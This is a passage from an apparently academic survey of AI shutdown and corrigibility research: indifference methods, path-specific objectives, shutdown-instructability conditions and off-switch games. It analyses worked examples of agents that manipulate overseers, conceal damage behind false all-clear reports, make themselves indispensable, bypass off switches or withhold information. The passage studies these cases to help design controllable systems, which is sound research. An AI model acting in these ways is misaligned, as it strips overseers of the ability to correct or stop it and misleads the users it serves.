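The utility-indifferent chatbot chooses its first action as if no request will come, so it expects 1 + γ if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't. The causally indifferent chatbot adds up its scores for the two possible requests. If β is the weight on shutting down when asked, this chatbot scores 1 + γ + β if it manipulates and 1 + β if it doesn't. Both chatbots therefore manipulate, however small the bonus γ is.

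The case violates an assumption in Carey and Everitt's proofs about the two methods, which is that an agent indifferent to the shutdown request will leave the human vigilant (sure to ask for a shutdown when one is needed).

Real designers would not write a bonus for manipulation into a reward. But a chatbot's flattery would have the same effect as γ if it earned better ratings and also made dissatisfied users less likely to leave.

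### Variables that move with the request

In these examples, the influence is a by-product of pursuing a direct gain. Armstrong and Gorman argued in 2021 that an agent can also steer a protected variable when the only gain comes through that variable. They were criticizing the recommender proposed by Carey and colleagues, which predicts clicks from the user's original opinions so that it gains no reward by changing them.

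Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The game can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. To remove the incentive for this trick, the designers predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

The fix works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is equally good. Losing to either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the player's ranking of the two swords depends on which one the opponent carried. With that ranking held at its original value, the agent predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the agent gains nothing from the trick.

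Suppose an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. A player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one, so the player's ranking and skill change together. To evaluate the trick, the agent has to predict what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but the data contain no such player. That player would buy the sword if rankings drive purchases and the mace if skill does. Both theories fit every recorded match, and an agent that has learned that skill drives purchases will keep using the trick even though its objective has changed.

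An overseer's mood could have the same role as the player's skill. Suppose a relaxed overseer always lets the agent continue and a tense one always requests a shutdown. Then no one can tell from the records whether the agent's reward depends on the request or on the mood. Consider the original example, where persuasion lowers the agent's score by 1, with only the request held fixed. If the agent's model attributes the reward to the request, persuading scores 5 and staying silent scores 6. If it attributes the reward to the mood, persuading scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the agent persuades.

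Armstrong and Gorman expect these designs to be undermined in most realistic cases by mutual information, which two variables have when knowing one helps to predict the other. A manipulative action also changes other variables, and those changes are correlated with high reward. Collecting more data is of limited help, because a player who picks up the mace skill but keeps the old ranking will be unusual, perhaps an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose everybody's opponents based on what the artist did.

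Everitt accepted that an agent can influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially if the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. Everitt and colleagues had added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name to exclude such influence. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, since the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The example of the overseer's mood supports this, because the agent in it behaves exactly as an ordinary agent would.

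Holtman responded by improving the diagram. If skill changes with the ranking, designers should draw it as a separate variable and hold it fixed too. The diagram may need other routes of influence as well, since an opponent who steals everything a player owns also makes that player buy replacements. Each route the designers cut makes the agent worse at selling weapons, and Holtman notes that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same thing. Holtman therefore prefers to say that such methods suppress an incentive rather than remove it.

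This reply seems right about where the error lies, since a diagram with an arrow from the overseer's mood to the reward would have shown an incentive to control the mood. But designers would have to list everything about an overseer that changes along with the request, which could include trust, attention and workload.

Carey and colleagues saw part of the difficulty in 2020, writing that the click predictor must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggested a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on users who each saw a single post. Holtman objects that posts do not act independently, and that one post per user leaves little training data. Armstrong and Gorman instead suggest using a random future event that the agent can neither predict nor affect, such as the erasure of an oracle's answer. Every combination of action and event then really occurs, so the agent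 never has to guess about impossible cases. The drawback is that the reward has to depend on such an event.

### A definition that includes side effects

In the revised theory of incentives, Carey defines an impact incentive to cover influence of any kind, whether or not it helps the agent. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy. Write H^π(ε) for the request that comes under policy π when the chance inputs take the value ε, and let δ measure the distance between two requests. The agent has an impact incentive on the request if, under every optimal policy π,

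δ(H^π(ε), H^π′(ε)) > c for some ε,

where π′ is the baseline policy and c is a threshold that the analyst chooses. If the policies themselves involve chance, the left side is an average.

The baseline is an agent that leaves the overseer alone. When persuasion lowers the agent's utility by 1, the path-specific agent does the same, so it has no impact incentive. When the conversation instead adds 2 to its utility, the agent talks, and three overseers in ten who would have requested a shutdown no longer do. The agent now has an impact incentive on the request but still no instrumental control incentive.

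The graphical test is only whether the request and the reward are both downstream of the agent's decision. No path has to run through the request to the reward. If the request is not downstream, it is the same under every policy. If the reward is not downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact by definition. If both are downstream, each can be set to copy the agent's decision, and then the only optimal policy produces a different request from a baseline that does the opposite.

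An overseer who reacts to what the agent does is always downstream of the agent's decision. So if the agent can affect its own reward, the graph alone cannot rule out an impact incentive on that overseer. Determining whether there is one requires the model's specific probabilities and rewards.

The new concept also helps with a puzzle that Carey credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose an agent has learned from experience that persuading is worth 8 and staying silent 6, as in the original example. If we treat the whole system as the agent, it has an instrumental control incentive on the request. But we could also treat only the part that looks up the two values and picks the larger as the agent. Its goal is then the number it looks up, and no path to that number runs through the overseer, so the instrumental control incentive disappears, but the impact incentive remains. The system is physically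 the same under both descriptions, and its effect on the overseer may be as finely tuned as before.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case with two learning components. An actor chooses actions to get a good score from a critic, which learns to predict the real reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world, although it has no such incentive under the definition for a single decision and a single agent. A diagram that leaves out how the critic arrived at its scores can therefore make a manipulative system look harmless.

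### Preferences that drift under a random recommender

Farquhar and colleagues measured leftover influence in a simulated content recommender designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A user type's preferences determine how likely its members are to click on each type of article, and its loyalty determines how often they visit. The recommender shows each visitor an article and gets a reward of 1 per click. Users who click become more loyal, and users become slightly more interested in the type of article they saw.

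The recommenders are small neural networks. Gradient descent improves each network's guesses about its current visitors, and every ten steps a second process replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. The second process can favour a network for making its users more predictable, because predictable users bring more clicks later. The researchers treated preferences as delicate, but not loyalty, because they thought a recommender could fairly earn loyalty through good service.

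For the path-specific versions, they changed the score that decides which networks to copy, so that it no longer used the preferences the network had helped to shape. They tried three substitutes:

- the users' preferences at the start;
- the preferences that would have developed if a recommender had chosen articles at random;
- a rule under which each user type's favourite article becomes slightly more popular at every step.

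They compared these with ordinary training and with context swapping, an earlier remedy that moves the networks to different users at every step so that a network does not benefit from users it has changed. They ran each method for 2,000 training steps with 100 random seeds.

All three path-specific versions reduced the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the random-recommender baseline did slightly better. Accuracy hardly fell, and loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. Context swapping seemed to work early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

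Preferences still changed under every method, even when the recommender chose articles at random. People in the simulation come to like what they see, so showing them any article changes their preferences. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it repeatedly shows each user the same kind of article. This part of the drift comes from recommending accurately, so removing an incentive cannot eliminate it.

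Holtman gives a simple example of the influence that a change of objective can prevent. A site offers a reader five posts in a row, and the reader leaves at the first one they don't click. Readers click a post about cats half the time. They click a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but those who do become fond of pandas and click every panda post after that. Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts bring about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If a recommender is designed as if opinions were fixed, the expected number of clicks from pandas is only about 0.66, so it shows cats. But if readers clicked a first panda post 51% of the time, this recommender would also show pandas, and the readers who clicked would become just as fond of them.

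### Whether an overseer's judgement is stable

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, and even use as a mallet. They also compare it to software that makes you type a project's name before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletion but does not stop a vandal. Path-specific objectives suit states like these, where accidents do little harm but deliberate attacks could do a lot.

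One bad case shows that a state is unstable, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a state is stable. If deliberate actions can damage something, the same actions could in principle occur without the intention. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and only evidence can show how stable a state is. Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political beliefs. Decoupled approval and the other designs they reinterpret as path-specific objectives need the same assumption, which they say nobody had acknowledged before. Carey still calls stability an open question for every example in the thesis.

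The influence that remains after the incentive is removed probably differs between the shutdown mechanism and the overseer who uses it. Designers can isolate a button and its wiring. Overseers can think critically about what they hear, as people do about politics, but political beliefs also resist influence because rival sides argue for different views. An overseer may know the agent mainly through its own reports, with nobody arguing against them.

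The agent's side effects also tend to be systematic rather than random. Farquhar and colleagues worry that the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, may also be the content that would radicalise them. Similarly, the work that best completes a task may also be the work that most reassures an overseer. A long run of good results gives the overseer a sensible reason to check less often, but it also leaves them less prepared for the first bad one.

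Small effects also add up. Suppose each useful conversation lowers the chance of a shutdown request by 2% of its current value. The first conversation lowers it from 0.4 to 0.392, a change nobody would notice, but after 50 conversations it is about 0.15. Tests of single conversations could therefore find no problem with an overseer's judgement even if it fails over a year of work.

Researchers could measure the remaining influence directly by randomly assigning overseers to the agent or to a trusted system, planting the same faults in both, and comparing how often the overseers step in. This experiment would detect both deliberate influence and influence that arises as a side effect, and it would not require guessing how a particular overseer would otherwise have behaved.

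### Not trying to influence, and trying not to

An impact penalty aims to make the agent actively avoid influencing its overseer, whereas the designs so far aim only for an agent that does not try to. The penalty subtracts λδ(H, H′) from the reward, where δ measures the difference between the actual request H and the request H′ that would have come under a baseline policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Carey notes that, for a given expected reward, this keeps the impact as small as possible.

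To compare the two approaches, suppose the agent can stay silent or have one of two conversations with the overseer, each of which clarifies the task and adds 2 to the agent's utility. One reassures the overseer and lowers the chance of a shutdown request from 0.4 to 0.1. The other warns the overseer about a fault and raises the chance to 0.7. The agent receives a penalty of 20 whenever the overseer's decision differs from what it would have been after silence. Each conversation changes the decision of three overseers in ten, so the average penalty for each is 6.

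| Objective | Stay silent | Reassure | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Path-specific objective | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary reward with impact penalty | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The ordinary agent reassures the overseer. The path-specific agent is equally willing to reassure or warn the overseer, so a slightly larger direct gain from reassurance would make it choose reassurance. The penalised agent says nothing. It avoids reassuring the overseer but gives up a conversation that would have helped with the task, and it is even less willing to give a warning.

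A penalty also brings back the kind of incentive that the other designs remove. The diagram now has a path from the agent's decision through the request to the penalty, so the agent gains by keeping the request close to the baseline. If its work has alarmed an overseer who would otherwise have let it continue, it can reduce the penalty by calming the overseer. If designers measure the distance from a fixed starting value, the agent also has a reason to counter other people's influence, such as a colleague's warning to the overseer.

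Carey gives the example of political activists who use a recommender to spread extremism. If the designers want the recommender to defend its users' views by suppressing that material, a penalty is suitable. If they only want to stop the recommender itself from manipulating users, and are content for users to discover new interests, a path-specific objective is better. A penalty requires a clear idea of how the protected variable should behave. This is hard to specify for an overseer's decision, because the decision the overseer would have made if the agent had done nothing is seldom the right standard for judging what the agent has done.

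A penalty can be easier to measure than a path-specific score because it can compare two rates that experimenters can observe, how often overseers request a shutdown under the agent and how often they do so under the baseline. But these rates can be equal even when the agent has changed what individuals request. The chatbot that made every user ask for the opposite of what they wanted left the overall rate of requests at one half, so a penalty on that rate would have been zero.

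## What human control requires beyond removing the incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence its overseer's request may also have no incentive to keep the overseer informed, obey, or stay easy to replace. A chatbot could leave its users' decisions alone and then ignore them. It could obey every request but never tell users why they might want to make one. It could become so entangled in a user's affairs that the user would not dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt therefore define control by the agent's behavior and its consequences, not by its incentives. They call an agent beneficial if the human's expected utility, E[U], is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. An agent has what they call shutdown instructability if it meets three conditions that together guarantee it is beneficial.

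### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write k for whatever the overseer knows when deciding whether to request a shutdown, and U_{S=0} for the utility the human would get if the agent shut down. The conditions are:

- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If the request is "shut down", the agent and all its subagents stop.
- Vigilance: if E[U | k] < E[U_{S=0} | k], then H=0. The overseer asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, a shutdown would be better. The agent has to ensure this with probability one.
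- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down does no harm.

Because obedience is defined using an intervention, it covers requests that the overseer never makes. Carey and Everitt define a weaker version that only requires the agent to obey the requests it receives. A chatbot whose users never want to leave could meet the weaker condition even if it would have ignored a request to leave.

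Vigilance is the condition that deals with hidden information. The expected utility used to judge it depends on the agent's actual policy, including any concealment. Suppose an agent always reports that all is well, but half the time does damage worth −3 and otherwise does good worth 1. An overseer who hears that all is well expects −1 from letting the agent continue, and has to ask for a shutdown every time to count as vigilant. If the agent reported the damage, the overseer could ask for a shutdown only when it was needed. An overseer who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always asking for a shutdown, but the agent has to tell them more to avoid being shut down.

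A version of the chatbot example shows how each condition can fail on its own. The conversation is worth 1 to the half of users who enjoy it and −3 to the other half. As in the chatbot's second model, manipulation makes half of the dissatisfied users fail to ask for a shutdown. The chatbot can also move a user's passwords and appointments into its own memory, so that losing the chatbot would be worth −5 to the user.

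| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Cautious | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | yes | yes | yes | ½ |
| Leave the user alone and ignore requests | no | yes | yes | −1 |
| Manipulate and obey | yes | no | yes | −¼ |
| Become indispensable and obey | yes | yes | no | −1 |

In the last row, the dissatisfied users lose 3 by keeping the chatbot and 5 by stopping it. They are therefore right not to ask it to stop, and it would stop if they did. Carey and Everitt added the caution requirement to rule out this case.

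The three conditions are enough to guarantee that E[U] is at least 0. In situations where a shutdown would be better for the human than what the agent is going to do, a vigilant overseer asks for one and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets exactly what a shutdown gives. In all other situations, what the agent is going to do is at least as good as a shutdown. Averaged over all situations, E[U] is therefore at least E[U_{S=0}], which caution makes at least 0.

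The three conditions don't require an agent to be useful. An agent that shuts down the moment it starts meets all of them, provided that stopping does no harm. Caution also requires only that shutdown do no harm on average. An agent would count as cautious if its shutdown made one user in a hundred 50 units worse off and everyone else 1 unit better off.

Soares and colleagues' earlier definition of corrigibility is stricter about manipulation. Their corrigible agent helps its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures, and ensures that any agents it creates are corrigible too. Obedience covers most of this for shutdown, because S=0 only if the request gets through and the subagents have stopped. But the three conditions still allow some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates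 people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer would let it continue because the total effect is good.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* has weaker requirements. It focuses on agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and requires only that they shut down on request, do not try to prevent requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. It leaves out deception in general, as well as repairing and preserving safety measures. An agent that merely fails to mention a danger could meet these requirements, but it would fail Carey and Everitt's unless the overseer requested a shutdown anyway.

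Carey and Everitt's conditions concern behaviour, so testers can check them without knowing what an agent intends or whether it maximises anything. The conditions also apply to a particular pairing of agent and human, so the same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with a sceptical user but not with a trusting one.

### Stopping without a request

Vigilance requires somebody to watch the agent, which may be impractical. An agent could instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if

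E[U | k] < E[U_{S=0} | k] implies P(S=0 | k) = 1.

Shutdown alignment uses the same test for when a shutdown is needed, but does not require the overseer to request one. A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious is beneficial, by the same argument without the step in which the overseer requests shutdown.

Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but not the other way round. The chatbot that scrambled its users' requests and then did the opposite of what they asked is shutdown aligned because every user got the right outcome, but it is not shutdown instructable because it disobeys every request it receives.

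Carey and Everitt prove that some agents can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the overseer vigilant and then obeying, in the weaker sense of obedience. This holds for a cautious agent that does not always shut down, whose choice at D2 determines whether it stops, and that can never rule out that the human would be better off with a shutdown. The last condition matters most, because an agent that cannot tell when it should stop needs someone to tell it, unlike one that is sure it can tell, such as the chatbot that reverses its users' requests.

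### An overseer who changes their mind

The difference between doing what people want and doing what they ask becomes clear when what they want changes. Suppose the chatbot's users now care only about whether it obeys them, and value being obeyed at 1 and being disobeyed at −1. The chatbot that reverses their requests gives them −1 every time. Shutting it down immediately would give them 0 on average, because half of them ask for shutdown.

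Alex Turner proposed that people want corrigible agents because they want non-obstruction, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. In Carey and Everitt's formal version, the agent's policy stays fixed while the human's utility function changes, which also changes how the human makes requests. The agent is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, the human's expected utility with the agent, E[U], is at least E[U_{S=0}], the expected utility if the agent is shut down.

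No agent can guarantee non-obstruction for a human who changes so much that they stop paying attention. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the overseer remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

One direction follows from the earlier proof. Obedience does not depend on what the human values or why they made the request, so it still holds after the change, and vigilance holds by assumption. The argument about the two groups of situations then shows that the agent is at least as good as a shutdown. For the other direction, suppose the agent ignores one request in a thousand. A human for whom being ignored is worth −1,000,000 loses 1,000 on average by making a request, and would do better with a shutdown.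 A similar construction works if the overseer occasionally fails to ask when they should.

The theorem does not involve caution. The chatbot that made itself indispensable is non-obstructive because −1 is better than −5, but its users are still worse off than if they had never used it.

Carey and Everitt use the theorem to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability one, since any lapse leaves some possible human without proper control. This standard is very strict because it allows the human to have any utility function. If there is a limit to how much harm ignoring a request can do, an agent that very rarely ignores one does limited harm. But if the agent's mistakes could be catastrophic, that limit might be too high to be very reassuring.

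### What four methods have to assume

Carey and Everitt prove what each of four methods achieves and under what assumptions. The first two are utility indifference and causal indifference, each with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. The third trains the agent to learn the human's preferences and maximise the human's utility. The fourth, constrained optimisation, maximises any reward the designers choose, but only over policies that satisfy the three conditions.

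| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent's best first action, if it takes for granted that it will continue, leaves the overseer vigilant and leaves the agent able to obey. Both requests are always possible. No policy makes shutdown harmful on average. | Weak shutdown instructability |
| Causal indifference | The best policy leaves the overseer vigilant and is cautious. At least one policy is obedient. | Shutdown instructability |
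| Learning the human's preferences | By D2, the agent knows the human's preferences and what the overseer knew. D2 settles whether it stops. The overseer never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better. | Shutdown alignment |
| Constrained optimisation | At least one policy satisfies all three conditions, and the designers can tell which policies do. | Shutdown instructability |

The two indifference methods depend on human vigilance but do nothing to create it, so an indifferent chatbot could manipulate its users for a small bonus.

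Hudson says that the corrigibility transformation secures obedience, and that designers can address vigilance and caution through the goal they apply it to. That goal would then have to reward the agent for keeping its overseer informed, and this requirement most needs explaining.

Preference learning avoids the problem of vigilance, but it requires knowing the human very well. It is sure to make an agent shutdown aligned if the agent knows the human's preferences by D2. But the theorem that shutdown alignment can force an agent to be obedient applies only if the agent is still unsure whether the human wants it to stop. An agent that knows the human's preferences will usually be sure of this, and then nothing ensures that it obeys.

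Constrained optimisation is sound almost by definition, because its constraints are the three conditions. Suppose the chatbot's reward is 1 when the conversation continues. In the table of chatbots, the one that ignores requests and the one that becomes indispensable each earn 1, the one that manipulates users but obeys them earns ¾, and the one that leaves users alone and obeys them earns ½. The constraints rule out all but the last.

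But two of the constraints, vigilance and caution, depend on the human's utility, U. Vigilance depends on whether a user should have asked for a shutdown, which requires comparing the value to them of the conversation and of a shutdown. Caution refers to U directly. Suppose the designers wrongly believe that an unwelcome conversation is worth 0 instead of −3. They would then conclude that nobody ever needs a shutdown, so every user would count as vigilant however the chatbot treated them. The constraints would allow manipulation, and the chatbot would manipulate users to earn ¾, leaving them with a true expected utility of −¼. The chatbot would still obey, because obedience does not depend on U.

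Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had the human's true utility function could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for instructions. People want agents that accept correction because the designers might have got the utility function wrong. A method that takes the true function as an input therefore can't be a satisfactory solution, though Carey and Everitt note that obedience and vigilance would still help if the human later changed their mind.

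The definitions of vigilance and caution specify what to aim for, but designers still have to approximate both conditions without knowing U. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, training the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, and tools that detect lying. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short of probability one, and leave it to later work to determine how close to one is enough.

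### The off-switch game

An advantage of preference learning is that an agent trying to do what the human wants, but unsure what that is, may have an incentive to let the human correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a simple setting. The agent is considering an action that is worth U_a to the human. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or wait and let the human choose between the action and the off switch. The agent's reward is the human's utility, but only the human knows U_a.

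Suppose an agent is about to reorganise its overseer's files. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the overseer will like the result, worth 10, and a 20% chance that the overseer will hate it, worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent waits, the overseer allows the good reorganisation and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore waits, and it prefers being stopped whenever the overseer intervenes, because the overseer intervenes only when the action would do harm.

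In general, let π(U_a) be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U_a. The agent's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0).

Here Δ = 8 − 4 = 4. With a perfectly rational overseer, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the agent learns from the overseer's choice whether U_a is positive, and free information never hurts a decision-maker.

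The overseer's choice has to depend on what the action is worth. If a lightning strike cut the power half the time regardless of that worth, waiting would give ½ × 4 = 2, which is worse than acting. This dependence separates the game from the earlier designs. Under utility indifference, the agent loses nothing when it is shut down, whereas here it treats a shutdown as evidence that it was wrong.

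The general framework is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an agent share a reward that only the human knows, and the agent learns about it from what the human does.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Real overseers sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. If the overseer of the files makes either mistake with probability e, waiting gives 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is better than acting if and only if e is below one third. The more confident the agent is, the lower e must be for waiting to be better.

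| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

The last row holds in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of the human's preferences waits only for an overseer who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first signals their preferences and the agent estimates them. If the human is not fully rational, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

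For an agent whose belief about U_a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overseer overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because overrulings are not random, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how sensibly the overseer chooses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

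Designers sometimes want an agent to act without waiting for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the child an off switch. But the agent makes the same calculation when it wrongly judges an adult overseer to be like the toddler.

Designers cannot fix this by keeping the agent unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Additional uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the off switch is the agent's only source of information about what the human wants. They point out that an agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.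 An agent that learns quickly moves down the table, so its willingness to wait may disappear as it becomes more capable.

### Agents with the wrong beliefs

An agent can also be sure of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One time in ten, a sign error by the programmers makes the agent believe that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. The agent then prefers this action whatever θ is, so nothing the human says about θ will change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the agent has this error and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

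Giving the human a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on and so has no incentive to stop. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This is worth 1 when the agent works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. It fails if the agent can find a way to avoid receiving the instruction.

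Carey argues that an off switch is for occasions when everything else has gone wrong. The theorems about deference assume that the agent's reward model and prior beliefs are right, but these might be among the things that have gone wrong. Similarly, Hudson argues that the deference result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise the human's utility, and nobody has worked out how to build one. It seems better to rely on one small part of the system that people can check than on the correctness of all the agent's beliefs.

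The agent's beliefs about the overseer matter as much as its beliefs about rewards. In an appendix, Carey and Everitt imagine an overseer who wants one of three things. Manipulating the overseer either shifts their request to the next of the three or has no effect, and the agent has a prior over these two possibilities. The preference learner manipulates the overseer and corrects for the effect it thinks more likely, because it expects a utility above ⅔ from doing so. If it guesses wrong, the overseer's expected utility is −⅔, which is worse than a shutdown. An agent that follows the request without manipulating the overseer gets an expected utility of ⅔, whichever effect manipulation would have had.

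### When the agent and the overseer see different things

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Even when the human is perfectly rational, wants the same thing as the agent and can be asked without penalty, the agent sometimes does better by bypassing the off switch.

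In one example, an agent has code that will delete files for its user. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the user's operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

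If the agent always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the agent runs the code for 1.0 without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about the code for 2.0. The user answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1¾. But the agent now sometimes runs the code for 1.0 on version 2.0, which the user would have stopped if they had known what the code was.

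Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss, and that if the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. The second case is the worrying one, because concern about shutdown is greatest for agents that know more than their overseers.

Between the extremes, the obvious remedies of giving the user more information or the agent less can lead the agent to ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the user can see the whole number, the average payoff rises to 1⅓, but the agent stops asking about one of the two kinds of code.

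Communication helps if the agent can convey enough. In the file example, an agent that could tell the user which kind of code it had could leave every decision to them. The user would stop both bad combinations, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the agent would have no need to bypass the user. But if the agent can't convey everything it has seen, more communication can make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one more possible message turns an agent that always asks into one that almost never does.

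If a user decides only from what they can see and draws no conclusion from the fact that the agent asked, giving them more information can lower the payoff. An agent that could choose what this user sees might therefore do better by withholding information. This is the reverse of ensuring vigilance, even though the agent's only goal is the payoff it shares with the user.

Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the game may capture only part of what people care about, so it can be undesirable for an agent to bypass the switch even when doing so raises that payoff. They leave open how often their examples arise in practice and what happens over many rounds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the game to argue for giving the agent more than one thing to value. It formally defines truthfulness, reversible actions, and an off switch that still works when the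 human uses it, and shows that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted one-round version of the game.

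## Whether the diagram describes a trained AI system

The results about incentives hold for whatever system a diagram describes, but a trained AI system may not match its diagram. The graph may omit a path to the overseer and on to the reward, which can make a manipulative design look harmless. The system may pursue a different reward from the one in the graph, which gives it incentives the graph doesn't show. It may also be far from optimal, in which case it may have an incentive and never act on it.

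One experiment that bears on all three assumptions is to remove the path through the overseer's decision and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If the system flatters its overseer just as much when approval no longer benefits it, something else must be causing the flattery. Removing the path properly is difficult.

### Finding an agent by changing its world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the ground is icy and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese is instead usually on the left, and the mouse learns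 this, it goes left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would not move if the pipe became wider.

Kenton and colleagues record such facts by giving every variable a second node, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one, with all the others held fixed, changes the other. The mouse's policy has arrows from the mechanisms of the ice and the cheese. The procedure also cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, to separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese. The procedure uses the pattern of responses to work out which variables are decisions and which are utilities. It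 recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change.

To apply this to an overseer, testers would change how the overseer's request affects the agent's reward, let the agent adapt, and see whether it treats the overseer differently.

By this definition, an agent must be able to adapt when the effects of its actions change. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it does not change its behaviour if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. For a trained network whose weights no longer change, the agent is usually the training process rather than the network itself.

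A chatbot may learn to flatter because flattery prevented shutdowns during training. If testers later cut the path from flattery to the shutdown decision, the chatbot may keep flattering because it is no longer being trained, and they could wrongly conclude that the path had nothing to do with it. They would have to train a second chatbot with the path cut, much as the MONA experiments compared agents trained with and without credit for later steps. However, a language model can react within a conversation, without further training, when somebody tells it that the consequences of its actions have changed.

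### A false all-clear

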